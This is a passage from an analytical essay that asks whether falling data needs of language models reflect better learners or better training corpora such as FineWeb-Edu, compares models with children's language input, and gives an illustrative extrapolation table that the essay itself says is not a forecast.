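The first premise is well supported, although most published trends measure compute, and tokens fall less than compute if models shrink along with their training text. The premise concerns a fixed score, so it is compatible with developers using more text every year, as they have.

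The second premise is about what the comparison means. A pupil who finishes a course in half as many pages after switching to a better textbook hasn't become a faster learner. Likewise, FineWeb-Edu greatly reduced the tokens needed to reach a given MMLU score without any change to the model or its training recipe. Someone who only wants to know how many words a machine must read to pass a test can reject this premise, but the answer describes the whole system and is little guide to how well the machine learns.

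FineWeb-Edu also supports the third premise, as does Patel and Han's grid, but it is much less certain how much of the measured gain in data efficiency came from the corpus. Changes to the models may well have accounted for more of the gain before 2019, when transformers were replacing older networks.

The argument implies that the trend overstates convergence, but not by how much. No one has measured the amount, which probably varies with the period and the test. Three objections challenge different parts of the argument.

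### Human input is curated too

Parents simplify their speech, teachers choose what to explain, and textbook writers leave out most of what they know. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a study of repetition in speech to children, describes this speech as simpler and more repetitive than speech between adults, with a smaller vocabulary. It cites findings that infants prefer it and find it easier to divide into words. On this view, children's input is curated too, so comparing a schoolchild with a model trained on raw web pages was always unfair, and better corpora have only removed the model's disadvantage.

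This is a good objection to the figure of 100,000. Suppose any learner needs ten times as much raw web text as well-chosen text. The gap between the learners themselves was then only 10,000x. Switching the model to well-chosen text would cut its data needs tenfold, once, and leave the 10,000x gap in place, so the fall in data needs would still be a poor measure of improvement in the learner.

The size of the handicap depends on the ability. It could be substantial for exam knowledge, since schools give children text similar to FineWeb-Edu's. It is probably smaller for basic grammar, since models gain little from speech addressed to children. Children may not even need adults to simplify their speech. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them. But they also cite evidence that children learning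 English benefit much more from being spoken to than from overhearing, so the question isn't settled.

### Choosing what to learn from may be part of learning

People learn selectively. Infants attend more to some voices than to others, and adults stop reading books that bore them. If this selection is part of what makes people efficient learners, a model's data filter may also count as part of the learner, and a better filter would then be progress towards human learning.

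Some training-data selection depends on the model itself. AMLM-Hard-Decay, the 2025 BabyLM winner at 10 million words, uses the model's own errors to select which words to practise. Bazin and colleagues note that ordering text by a model's responses can affect learning substantially, whereas orderings designed by people haven't brought consistent gains. Improvements that come from a model's own errors or responses should be credited to the learner.

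FineWeb-Edu's filter is different because it selects text before training and relies on ratings from Llama 3, which was trained on trillions of tokens. If the filter counts as part of the learner, then every token it screened must count as part of the learner's input, just as Frank's estimates count the words that people produce around a child, whether or not the child listens. Counted this way, the FineWeb-Edu model needed more text than the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb, even before adding the text that trained Llama 3.

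### For forecasts, the source may not matter

A company planning next year's model can use a better corpus just as well as a better optimiser. To predict the model's cost or score, it may need only a trend that combines gains from both. This doesn't conflict with the argument about convergence, which concerns what we can infer about learning from the trend.

Whether a gain in data efficiency comes from better data or a better learner affects how long it is likely to last and where it applies. A strict filter loses much of its value once training runs use up the best pages, and someone training a model on a rare language or a small company's records can't discard nine tenths of the material. A better learner would help most in those cases, which are also where people's ability to learn from little data is most useful. Forecasters trying to predict when machines will cope with scarce data should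 give more weight to experiments like Kim and colleagues', which keep the text fixed and improve only the training recipe.

### An illustration, not a forecast

Extrapolating to a 100,000x gap makes the effect of the confound easier to see. If data needs fall by a factor r each year, closing the gap takes

t = ln(100,000)/ln r

years. The table uses the yearly rate from Ho et al.'s historical trend and two from Patel and Han's grid. All three are compute rates, so the third column assumes that model size stays fixed. The last column assumes that tokens fall only with the square root of compute, which halves the yearly progress on a log scale and doubles the time.

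| Rate | Fall in compute per year | Years at fixed model size | Years with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 3x | 10 | 21 |
| Recipes and corpora together | 1.57x | 26 | 51 |
| Recipes alone | 1.24x | 54 | 107 |

Within the grid, leaving out the corpora roughly doubles the time, from 26 years to 54. The difference between 10 and 26 years also has other causes, since the historical trend covers different years and much larger models, and uses a different measure of performance.

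These times are not predictions of when a machine will learn like a person. The 100,000x figure isn't a gap on any one test, and the calculation assumes a constant rate for decades, which is especially doubtful for gains from filtering. Errors in the estimate of children's input have less effect, since replacing 100,000x with 43,000x or 720,000x, the ends of the range for a 13-year-old, changes each time by less than a fifth. Choosing an ability with a gap of only 1,000x would cut the times by 40%.

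The slowest rate, 1.24x a year at a fixed model size, may also underestimate how fast the learner can improve. It comes from recipes whose developers mostly wanted to save compute, while text was still plentiful. Kim and colleagues tried to save text instead, and measured a token multiplier of 3.75x within one project. The same gain would take about six years at the slowest rate.
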